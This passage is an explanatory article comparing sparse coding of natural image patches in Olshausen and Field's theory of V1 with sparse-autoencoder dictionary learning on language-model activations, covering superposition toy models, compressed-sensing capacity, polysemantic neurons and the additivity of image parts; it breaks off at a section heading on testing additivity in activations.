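# Sparse coding of sensory input and dictionary learning on network activations: how they differ

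## What are the two methods, and how are they related?

Sparse coding represents each data point, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a shared dictionary, which an algorithm learns from many data points. Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave the idea its best-known form in 1996 to explain why neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, respond to particular stimuli. Since about 2022, researchers who study how artificial neural networks work internally have applied nearly the same equation to a trained network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and hope that the learned patterns will show what the network represents.

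The two fields share an equation, but whether results from one apply to the other depends on what the equation's terms stand for in each.

### Sparse coding of images

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, began with the assumption that an image patch is a weighted sum of patterns. Let the vector x hold the brightness of every pixel in the patch. Let D be the dictionary, a matrix whose columns d₁, d₂, … are the dictionary elements (Olshausen and Field's own term was "basis functions"), each of them a little image of the same size as the patch. The coefficient zᵢ is the weight of element i in this particular patch:

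x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … = Dz

The dictionary stays the same for all patches, while the coefficients change from one patch to the next. Learning means finding the D and the z's that make the following quantity small, on average over many patches:

E = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum over all pixels of the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases as coefficients become more active. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of S (|z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²)) and got qualitatively similar results. Each form gives a smaller penalty for one large coefficient than for the same activity spread over several. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, so a larger λ gives fewer active elements but a worse reconstruction.

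The minimisation alternates between z and D. For each patch, the algorithm holds D fixed and searches for the best z. After a batch of patches, it adjusts D slightly to reduce the remaining error. Doubling an element's length and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the penalty, so the algorithm also has to control the lengths. Olshausen and Field did this by rescaling the elements during training to keep the variance of every coefficient equal.

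A two-pixel example shows what the penalty does. Take three elements, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the patch x = (3, 4). Both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ reproduce the patch exactly, as does any weighted average of the two, so they all have zero reconstruction error. With S(z) = |z| and λ = 1, the penalty is 7 for the first and 5 for the second. The minimum is at z = (0, 0, 4.5), where the squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, for a total of 4.75. The penalty makes the solution use one element instead of two, and it also reduces that element's coefficient by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5.

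The best coefficients are 2.5 on d₁ for the patch (3, 0) and 3.5 on d₂ for the patch (0, 4). Adding the two patches gives (3, 4) again, for which only d₃ has a non-zero coefficient. So the model is linear from coefficients to image but non-linear from image to coefficients. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, thought this might explain the weak non-linearities that physiologists had seen in V1 cells that otherwise behave almost linearly.

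The toy dictionary has three elements for two pixels, so it is overcomplete, meaning that it has more elements than the data has dimensions. Older methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds mutually perpendicular directions of greatest variance, have at most one element per dimension. An overcomplete dictionary can represent each patch exactly in many ways, and the penalty determines which one is chosen. Its elements can also be more specialised, so each patch needs fewer of them. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning*, similarly explain the word "dictionary" as a stock of words from which a few suffice to describe any one image. They also point out that with D fixed and S(z) = |z|, finding z is a Lasso problem, a standard form of regression that sets most weights to zero. Sparse coding also learns D, whose elements are the regressors.

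### The penalty as a prior

The same objective follows from an assumption about how images arise. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, set out the argument in full. Suppose that a patch comes about in two steps: chance fixes the coefficients, and the patch is then the weighted sum plus noise,

x = Dz + ε

If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every pixel, the probability of seeing x, given the coefficients, falls off with the squared error:

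P(x given z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²)

For the coefficients, Lewicki and Olshausen assumed independence and a Laplacian distribution, P(zᵢ) ∝ exp(−θ|zᵢ|). This has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so an element is nearly absent from most patches and strongly present in a few. By Bayes's rule, the probability of z given x is proportional to the product of the two expressions. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and multiplying through by 2σ² leaves, apart from a constant,

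‖x − Dz‖² + 2σ²θ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

This is the sparse coding objective with λ = 2σ²θ. The coefficients that minimise it are the most probable ones given the patch, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Other penalties correspond to other priors. Olshausen and Field had already noted in 1996 that log(1 + z²) corresponds to a Cauchy prior. A Gaussian prior would give a z² penalty, making the coefficients a linear function of the patch, without the competition between elements shown in the toy example.

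The probabilistic reading gives λ a meaning, since noisier data and a more sharply peaked prior both justify a heavier penalty. It also lets us compare dictionaries by how probable each makes the data. And it shows that the original algorithm takes a shortcut. Strictly, learning D requires averaging over all the coefficients that might have produced a patch, but the 1996 method uses only the single best set. Lewicki and Olshausen trace the need for its extra rescaling step to this shortcut. Olshausen (1996) had already worked out the maximum-likelihood interpretation of his own algorithm in *Learning linear, sparse, factorial codes*, and found that it suggested how to adapt parameters previously held fixed.

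The objective is the right one if images arise from independent causes plus Gaussian noise, but none of this proves that they do.

### What the first experiment found

The receptive field of a simple cell in V1, the pattern of light that drives it, is known to be localised (it covers a small part of the visual field), oriented (it prefers edges or bars at one angle) and bandpass (it prefers detail of a certain fineness). Several groups had tried to get patterns with these properties by training algorithms on natural images. According to Olshausen and Field, no one had produced a full set that had all three properties and could also represent any image. PCA fails because its components spread over the whole patch, and most of them don't resemble any known cortical receptive field.

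Olshausen and Field first checked their algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse ingredients, including overlapping ones, and it recovered the ingredients. Then they turned to ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They filtered the photographs beforehand, because natural scenes have most of their power in coarse structure and the squared error would otherwise have measured little else. The dictionary had 192 elements, with random starting values, and training ran through about 400,000 presentations of patches of 16 by 16 pixels. (That is fewer elements than the 256 pixels in a patch. What counts for overcompleteness is the effective number of dimensions, and the filter had also suppressed the finest detail.)

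Nearly all the learned elements were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale. Only the low-frequency elements were not localised. Training raised the kurtosis of the coefficients, a measure of how peaked and heavy-tailed their distribution is, from 7 to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. To compare the model with physiology, Olshausen and Field mapped each coefficient's response to single spots of light, much as an experimenter would map a neuron. The resulting receptive fields looked very similar to the dictionary elements.

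The learned elements matched real cells well, but not exactly. Their average frequency bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with roughly 1.5 in simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with a ratio of about 2. The model did not explain direction selectivity, the preference of some cells for movement one way, or the strongly non-linear responses further along the visual pathway. The result was still very important because the objective includes only accuracy and sparsity, and nothing about the cortex, yet together with the photographs it is enough to produce the form of the receptive fields.

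### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

The newer work replaces the photographs with activations from a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that the layers then update one after another. An activation is the list of numbers computed at one layer for one token, typically several hundred to several thousand of them. In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, the layers are connected by a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer takes input from this sum and adds its output back. Researchers can collect activations from the residual stream or from inside a layer, and can get as many as they need by running the network on a large body of text.

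The individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If this is right and only a few features are present at once, an activation is a sparse sum of elements from an overcomplete dictionary. Bricken and colleagues call the resulting problem "mathematically identical" to classic dictionary learning.

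They solved it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network separate from the one under study. It has two parts:

encoder: z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

decoder: x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Here x is an activation, and b_d is a fixed vector that the encoder subtracts at the start and the decoder restores at the end. Each row of Wₑ acts as a template. Multiplying it with the activation gives a score, the bias bₑ shifts the score up or down, and the function ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. What survives is the list of coefficients z. The decoder is the sparse coding model again: the columns of W_d are the dictionary elements, and x̂ is their weighted sum plus the fixed vector. One encoder row together with its decoder column makes up a latent. Training adjusts all the matrices and biases at once to minimise

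‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

which is the old objective with S(z) = |z|, since the coefficients can no longer be negative. The loophole about lengths is there too. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, closed it by fixing the length of every dictionary element.

The two methods compute z differently. Sparse coding searches for the best coefficients for each data point separately, while a sparse autoencoder computes them with one multiplication and one threshold, using the same encoder for every input. This difference matters in the two-pixel example. Suppose the encoder uses the dictionary elements themselves as templates (tied weights), as Cunningham and colleagues did. Then d₁ scores 3 on both patches, (3, 4) and (3, 0). The best solution gives d₁ a coefficient of 0 on the first patch and 2.5 on the second, but no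 bias can produce both from the same score. If the encoder has its own weights, as in the work of Bricken and colleagues, a first row of (1, −1) with a bias of −0.5 gives the correct coefficient for both patches.

| | Sparse coding of images | Sparse autoencoder on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtered patches of natural photographs | Vectors recorded at one place in a trained network |
| Dictionary | Image patterns, which a person can look at directly | Directions in activation space, which a person reads through the inputs that trigger them |
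| Coefficients | Positive or negative; a model of the responses of V1 cells | Zero or positive; candidate signals that a feature is present |
| Inference | A fresh optimisation for every patch | One pass through a trained encoder |
| Test of success | Resemblance to measured receptive fields; efficiency as an image code | Whether people or language models can describe the latents; effect on the network's output when researchers alter them |

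The columns of this table differ in both the kind of data and the method of inference, so a difference caused by the encoder can be mistaken for one caused by the data, or the reverse. Earlier work helps separate the two causes, because for several years researchers ran the older kind of sparse coding on network representations, without an encoder.

### From word vectors to transformers

Word vectors were an intermediate step between sparse coding of photographs and dictionary learning on transformers. A word vector is a list of a few dozen to a few hundred numbers, which an algorithm derives from the words that appear near a given word in a large body of text. Word vectors work well in practice, but their individual entries mean very little to a reader. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) applied the sparse coding objective to word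 vectors, with a small additional penalty on the size of the dictionary. This turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, 91% of which were zero.

To test whether this helped, they showed human judges five words, four that ranked high on one dimension and one that did not. The judges picked out the odd word 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% of the time with the sparse ones. The sparse vectors also did better on average in tasks such as classifying text, which is a little surprising since the change was made partly for readability.

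Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, gave a reason to expect word vectors to be sums. A word like "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Under a simple statistical model of how text arises, they proved that the vector of such a word is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with weights given by how often each sense occurs. They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into single artificial words and recomputing the vectors. With ten merged pairs and a standard type of word vector, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.91 (1 would be perfect alignment). With 30,000 pairs, it fell to 0.77. They then recovered approximate senses from the vectors with sparse coding, for which they cite Olshausen and Field,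 using about 2,000 shared elements that they named atoms of discourse.

The one-pass encoder also has a precedent in work on word vectors. A 2017 study by Subramanian and colleagues, listed in *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), used a form of sparse autoencoder on word vectors and did better than Faruqui and colleagues on the same intruder test.

A word vector is the same wherever the word appears, but a transformer's activations depend on the whole surrounding text. Yun, Chen and colleagues published an early decomposition of these activations in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). Olshausen was one of the four authors, and they used sparse coding in the strict sense. They took activations of 768 numbers from every layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and learned a single dictionary for all the layers. Their model included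 an explicit Gaussian noise term. They required the coefficients to be zero or above and ran up to 1,000 steps of an iterative solver to find them. Training took about two days on a single graphics card.

One of their dictionary elements responded to the word "left". In the lowest layer, its coefficient did not distinguish "left" as the past tense of "leave" from the word's other uses, but by layer 4 it separated them almost completely. A classifier given only this coefficient identified whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as the 96.3% of a BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech. Other elements responded to broader patterns, such as a run of adjectives or a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets. So finding sparse, readable structure in transformer activations does not require an autoencoder.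 This work had already found it by running a separate optimisation for each data point, though the evidence came mostly from inspecting examples.

Work on superposition in 2022 gave researchers a new reason to apply dictionary learning to network activations and drew new people to the method. Several groups, including Lee Sharkey and colleagues, responded with interim reports on sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues built on Sharkey's report, which they credit with showing experimentally that an L1 penalty (the |z| form) can recover the true features behind a set of data. In their 2023 paper, they trained sparse autoencoders on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. By an automated score, the latents were easier to describe than the directions found by PCA and similar methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

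Bricken and colleagues followed in October 2023 with a much more detailed study of a simpler network, a one-layer transformer. They trained on 8 billion activations from its 512 neurons and closely examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents. They tried several of the classic algorithms before choosing the autoencoder, which they describe as a "weak dictionary learning algorithm" and preferred partly because it could handle that much data. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the move to models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

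## What do the sparse coefficients stand for?

In Olshausen and Field's theory of vision, the data comes from the outside world, and each coefficient stands for the activity of one neuron in V1. When researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to a language model, the data is the activity of the model's neurons, and each coefficient is the activation of one of the autoencoder's latents.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) noted this reversal in a footnote in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Dictionary learning began, they write, by treating biological neurons as the sparse factors behind natural images, while in their own work neurons are the data and features are the sparse factors to infer. They took their data from the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents.

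The reversal affects what anyone can check. A physiologist can lower an electrode into V1, show the animal a photograph and compare the cell's firing with the coefficient that the theory predicts. One of the 34 million latents responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but Claude 3 Sonnet has no unit whose output one could compare with that latent's coefficient. (Whether the model uses the corresponding direction is a separate question, which takes experiments on its output to answer.)

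In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest what a coefficient could stand for when no unit of the network carries it. They tentatively define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they hypothesise that real networks are noisy simulations of larger, much sparser ones. On that reading, the coefficients stand for neurons in both sensory coding and dictionary learning, but in dictionary learning the neurons belong to a hypothetical larger network. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is slightly circular and say they aren't very attached to it.

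They also explain why single cells might carry the coefficients in a brain when single entries of a residual stream do not. Every activation in the residual stream can be multiplied by a fixed invertible matrix without changing what the network computes, as long as the weights that follow undo the multiplication, so the individual entries have no special status. Biological neurons do, because firing uses energy, which may favour codes with few active cells, and because the neuron is the unit at which a brain can apply a non-linear function.

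### Expansion and compression

Sparse coding of images rests on the hypothesis that any one scene has only a few causes, such as edges at particular places, out of a great many possible ones. The pixels mix these causes together. V1 has more neurons than incoming fibres, and according to the theory, the extra neurons allow each cause to have its own cell, so the firing of a few neurons shows explicitly which causes are present.

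Superposition runs in the opposite direction, from many features to fewer dimensions. A language model could use an enormous number of features (Elhage and colleagues give the example of every person who has ever appeared in writing), but it has only a few thousand dimensions to represent them. Templeton and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that the network uses directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of M dimensions has room for only M exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with M.

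Both hypotheses assume sparse causes and lead to an overcomplete dictionary. But in the visual theory, the cortex expands the input, so the overcomplete code is supposed to exist in the brain. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network has compressed its features, and the researcher's autoencoder expands them afterwards.

### Superposition in toy models

Could a network learn such a compression at all? Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. Each training example was a list of N feature values, f₁ to f_N. A value was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature also had an importance Iᵢ, which set how heavily errors on it counted. The network squeezed the N values into M numbers and then tried to restore them:

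x = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The columns w₁, w₂, … of W are the feature directions, so the first line is the sparse coding model, x = Dz, except that the network's training determines the dictionary. Training minimised the sum of Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)². For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU.

The linear version always kept the M most important features and dropped the others, much as PCA would. The ReLU version did the same when the features were dense, but it represented more than M features as they became sparser. Given five features and two dimensions, it represented only the two most important features when they were dense, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity it represented four, arranged in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

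The loss shows why the linear network never does this. Up to details of the set-up, it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as more features have a direction of full length. The second grows when two directions overlap, because each feature then affects the readout of the other, which is called interference. In a linear network, representing an extra feature always increases the second sum by at least as much as it reduces the first.

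A ReLU can reduce this interference. If only one corner of the pentagon is active, with value 1, and all the directions have length 1, the readouts of the two neighbouring features are 0.31 and those of the two opposite features are −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero. Adding a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones too, but also lowers the active feature's readout by 0.31. If several features are active at once, their interference adds up and this method starts to fail, so it depends on sparsity.

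Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case exactly. Take two independent features, each of which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a single dimension to hold them. Let the features point in opposite directions, so that

x = f₁ − f₂

Decode f₁ as ReLU(x) and f₂ as ReLU(−x). If neither feature is present, x is 0 and both readings are correct. If only f₁ is present, x is 1, and if only f₂ is present, x is −1, and again both readings are correct. The decoder fails only when both are present, because they cancel and x is 0. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error on each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), and the share of variance explained is therefore

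R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 this is 0.89, for p = 0.01 it is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features get rarer.

A linear decoder can't do this. The best linear prediction of f₁ from x explains a share of f₁'s variance equal to their squared correlation. If each feature has variance v, x has variance 2v and its covariance with f₁ is v, so the squared correlation is v²/(v × 2v) = ½. This doesn't depend on p, so the best linear decoder explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features become. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a feature may still be present when a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression trained on activations) reads it badly.

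Sharing the dimension also gives a lower error than dedicating it to one feature, as long as p is below one half. A network that kept f₁ perfectly and always output zero for f₂ would have a total error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared code.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a similar two-feature problem while varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. Depending on these settings, the network ignored the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or stored the two in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. Outside researchers replicated the result and qualified it. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the loss exactly, leaving out the bias, and found a further outcome when features are dense and important, where the network gives both nearly the same direction and confuses them. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported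 that the diagram of outcomes looks quite different with other activation functions.

In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons were trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron handled a single feature when the features were dense, but many when they were very sparse. Even then, the network computed useful approximations. So, at least in a toy model, a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

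These experiments show that training can produce superposition when the features are sparse and independent and keeping them improves performance on the task. The experiments can't show that a language model meets those conditions, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks. They are more confident that superposition itself carries over than that the pentagonal arrangements of features do.

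It is also easy to remove superposition from the toy networks by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, but this raises the loss. If a language model whose neurons form a privileged basis were successfully trained this way, it would represent its features with single neurons, as Olshausen and Field proposed for V1. Elhage and colleagues expect such training to reduce performance substantially, which is one reason researchers prefer to leave the model unchanged and look for its dictionary afterwards.

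### How much can a network compress?

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics concerned with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, puts a limit on the compression. Suppose that a linear map squeezes N feature values into M numbers and that at most K of the features are active at a time. As Klindt and colleagues explain in *From superposition to sparse codes*, one can then recover all N values with high probability if

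M > C · K log(N/K)

where C is a constant that depends on the details.

If 100 of a million features are active at a time, and C is set to 1 for illustration, then K log(N/K) is 100 × log(10,000), or about 921 using natural logarithms. An activation of a thousand numbers could therefore carry a million features. Doubling the number of features to two million while keeping 100 active raises the requirement only to about 990, but doubling the number of active features to 200 raises it to about 1,700.

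The same calculation gives a rough estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet, where fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. If each of the 34 million latents matched a feature, the model would need about 3,500 dimensions, again with C = 1. Anthropic has not published the model's width, so this is a plausibility check at best.

The logarithm can make capacity look too large, because it holds K fixed while N grows. In the toy models each feature has a fixed probability p of being active, so a network with more features also has more of them active at once. Elhage and colleagues show that M must then grow in proportion to −N p log p, so the number of features grows linearly with the number of dimensions. Again ignoring the constant, about 145 features would fit per dimension if each were active once in a thousand tokens, and about 72,000 if each were active once in a million. Capacity therefore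 depends heavily on how rare the features are, which nobody has measured independently of a dictionary.

The guarantee also requires suitable directions (random ones will usually do) and a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation. Shi and colleagues show that if a single linear map has to read off every combination of active features instead, the width must grow almost as fast as the square of K. They also show that wide spacing between directions isn't sufficient. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are as spread out as they can be, and a ReLU decoder can exactly recover any non-negative feature that is active alone. But the three directions sum to zero, so an activation with all three features equally present is identical to one with none of them, and no decoder can tell the two apart.

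Compressed sensing also assumes one already knows the directions. Klindt and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a trained network, so they use sparse coding, which estimates the dictionary together with the coefficients. Estimating both is harder, and having enough dimensions does not guarantee a solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example in which two features always occur together in the data. No method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions, and their shared coefficient would stand for the pair.

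### What would count against each hypothesis?

The visual theory identifies coefficients with cells, so it makes predictions about cells. The learned elements should resemble measured receptive fields, and to a large extent they do. Most cells should be quiet most of the time when an animal looks at natural scenes. Because the elements compete to explain a patch, adding something to an image should sometimes silence a cell, as happened to d₁ in the two-pixel example when the patch changed from (3, 0) to (3, 4). Dense firing in response to natural scenes, or cells that showed no such competition, would count against the theory. The theory would also lose support if an objective without sparsity produced the same receptive fields, because the resemblance would no longer favour sparse coding in particular.

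Superposition is harder to test, since the coefficients can't be measured independently. Elhage and colleagues point to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Their toy models predict such neurons, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature, and predict more of them where features are rarer. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, which fits this prediction because floppy ears, for example, are rarer in images than edges. The first layer of neurons in language models is also extremely polysemantic. If that layer distinguishes senses of the same word (such as "die" in English and in German), its features would be very sparse.

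But polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Shi and colleagues describe two features on perpendicular directions, each aligned with a neuron. If the directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap and nothing has been compressed. They also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that random starting weights can leave several features on one neuron even when the network has room to give each feature its own. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore isn't enough to show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. That requires finding more feature directions than dimensions, together with a decoder that recovers every one of those features to a stated accuracy.

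The relation between a model's size and its performance provides a different kind of evidence. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, who argued that under strong superposition, interference should make the loss fall in proportion to 1/M. In published language models, Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. The match is encouraging, but they measured interference only in the model's last step, which turns activations into predicted tokens, and other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

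The superposition hypothesis would be in doubt if the features that matter to a network were no more numerous than its dimensions, or if so many were active at once that no decoder could separate them. It would also fail if activations were not sums of independent parts, which researchers can test more directly. Templeton and colleagues, who relied on the hypothesis to build 34 million latents, wrote in 2024 that it "still isn't that tested", and thought it quite plausible that some features occupy surfaces of several dimensions instead of single directions. The visual theory can at least be checked against real cells, while the clearest demonstrations of superposition still come from networks whose features the experimenters chose themselves.

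### Dictionaries fitted to recorded brain activity

Neuroscientists also treat neurons as the data when they want to know what a recording contains, so the exchange of roles is not a difference between brains and machines.

*Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* (Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues, 2025, *Neuron*) presents a method called DUNL. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, Matias and Tolooshams, 2025) explains the idea behind it. A neuron often responds to several things at once, and the responses overlap in time. DUNL models the neuron's average activity as a sum of short response shapes, called kernels, with a copy of a kernel placed at each event and scaled by a coefficient. The kernels are the dictionary, and the sparse coefficients record when events happened and how strongly the neuron reacted. The encoder is a network whose layers are the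 successive steps of an optimisation procedure.

When applied to dopamine neurons, DUNL split single-trial responses into one component for salience (how noticeable a stimulus is) and another for value. Its coefficients stand for parts of a neuron's response, whereas Olshausen and Field's stand for neurons themselves. DUNL's dictionary differs from those for language models because a kernel describes how activity changes over time, while a column of a sparse autoencoder's decoder describes a pattern across many units at one moment.

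How much DUNL discovers depends on what the researchers supply. In *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice*, a study of mouse olfactory cortex, DUNL was given the times of the odour pulses and learned one kernel for each neuron, so it had to estimate only the shape of the response and its strength at each pulse. Ba and colleagues see the same limitation in their own method and in sparse autoencoders for language models, because a person usually has to label the components. They also ask whether the components are the ground truth.

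In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues applied the same analysis to an artificial network and to brain recordings. They looked for directions in activity space and measured how similar the images that most excited each direction were to one another. The first brain dataset covered 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, of macaques viewing 1,379 images. The second covered 159 neurons in a region specialised for faces, and the third consisted of brain scans of eight people. In all three brain datasets, directions that combined several neurons (or several scanner voxels) were easier to interpret than single ones. The face-region result is the most striking because the team that made those recordings had concluded that individual neurons there encode separate,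 interpretable properties of a face.

Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition too, but their evidence is limited. They found the directions with K-means, which assigns each image to a single cluster. This is equivalent to a dictionary with one active element per data point, so it cannot show several features adding up. In the artificial network, K-means gave more interpretable directions than a sparse autoencoder did. But directions that mix neurons would also be more interpretable than single neurons if the features were perpendicular and only rotated away from the neuron axes, and the same advantage appeared in artificial networks before any training.

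*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) is an intermediate case. It applies sparse autoencoders to a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex, so the data is the activity of an artificial network that models biological neural activity.

Sparse codes and superposition could also coexist in a single brain. Elhage and colleagues mention a hypothesis from neuroscience that a brain area computes with a sparse code, then compresses it to send it to other areas through a limited number of fibres. If so, activity within V1 would fit Olshausen and Field's theory, while recordings from its outgoing fibres would need a learned dictionary to recover the features. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value experiment suggests that computation may not require a fully uncompressed code, because a network can compute on features that are still partly compressed.

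## Do images and activations add up from independent parts?

Writing a data point as x ≈ Dz, with a separate penalty on each coefficient, assumes that its parts combine by summing (additivity) and that the presence of one part gives no information about the others (independence). Either assumption can fail without the other. Simple arithmetic is enough to check additivity for photographs, because the optics of how their parts combine is known. There is no such theory for activations, so researchers have had to run experiments.

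### How objects and light combine in an image

An opaque object hides what is behind it. Suppose an object of brightness 0.8 is in front of a background of brightness 0.3. Where the object covers the background, a camera records 0.8, but a model that adds the two brightnesses predicts 1.1. An additive model can still reproduce the photograph if it has another element that subtracts 0.3 in the shape of the object, but that element doesn't correspond to anything in the scene.

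Photographs still don't add up from independent parts after the kind of filtering Olshausen and Field used. Filtering replaces brightness with local contrast, so edges stand out and uniform areas fall to about zero. Where one branch crosses in front of another, the rear branch's edges stop at the crossing, but a sum of two branch patterns continues both sets of edges through it.

The brightness of a surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. If the light is uniform across a patch, an additive model still works, because halving the light halves every coefficient. A shadow edge inside the patch is harder to model additively. Take a texture that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 in full light. A shadow that halves the light turns these values into 0.2 and 0.3. An additive "shadow" element that lowers the average by the right amount, 0.25, gives 0.15 and 0.35 instead,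 so the shaded texture has twice the contrast it should have. Taking the logarithm of brightness turns the product of light and reflectance into a sum, but it doesn't make occlusion additive.

### Replacing the sum with a maximum

If addition is the wrong rule for images, a model with a better rule might learn different patterns. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, tested this with maximal causes analysis. At each pixel, their model uses only the active element with the largest absolute value there. If two elements have the values −0.6 and 0.4 at a filtered pixel, the maximum rule gives −0.6, whereas addition gives −0.2.

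The rule only approximates occlusion. It is exact when all components have the same intensity, but it does not account for which object is in front. With unfiltered brightness, it would give the correct result for an object of 0.8 in front of a background of 0.3, but the wrong result for a dark object in front of a bright background. Bornschein and colleagues note that a model with explicit occlusion would be more accurate but would need more parameters and computation.

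They trained three models on the same patches. Standard sparse coding adds elements with continuous coefficients. Binary sparse coding also adds them, but each element is either present or absent. Maximal causes analysis also uses binary coefficients, but combines the elements with the maximum rule instead of adding them. Comparing the two binary models therefore isolates the effect of the combination rule. Both binary models also estimate the noise level and the sparsity from the data.

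All three models learned many Gabor-like elements, similar to those of 1996, with a few parallel light and dark stripes at one orientation. They differed in their number of globular elements, which are round spots with a surround of the opposite sign. At every dictionary size, standard sparse coding learned the fewest, binary sparse coding more, and maximal causes analysis by far the most. Recordings from V1 in macaques, ferrets and mice contain fewer globular receptive fields than maximal causes analysis predicts, but many more than the two additive models predict.

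Standard sparse coding doesn't need a separate element for round spots because it can add two crossed Gabor-like patterns and scale down the sum, which looks roughly like a spot. With binary coefficients, it can't scale the sum down, so the spot comes out too strong. Under the maximum rule, two crossed Gabor-like patterns never make a spot, so the dictionary has to contain one.

The maximum model also needed only four or five elements per patch, compared with seven or eight for binary sparse coding. Its elements usually lined up with actual edges, corners or ends of branches, whereas the additive models often combined elements that matched nothing in particular.

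The receptive fields are only indirect evidence against the additive theory of V1. Two earlier additive models also produced many globular elements, though only at particular settings of sparsity or dictionary size. Bornschein and colleagues reasonably reply that those settings are unlikely to be the best ones for the data. They also propose a more direct test with two crossing lines. An additive code should respond to the crossing quite differently from how it responds to each line alone, while responses under the maximum rule should stay more similar.

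Additive models still reproduce patches very well. On four example patches, standard sparse coding had normalised errors of 0.08 to 0.12, compared with 0.42 to 0.63 for the maximum model. Most of the gap comes from the maximum model's binary coefficients, since binary sparse coding had errors of 0.37 to 0.47. So a sum can reconstruct data accurately even when the data did not arise by summing. The same caution applies to activations, where a low reconstruction error is often the first evidence that a dictionary fits.

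### Testing additivity in activations

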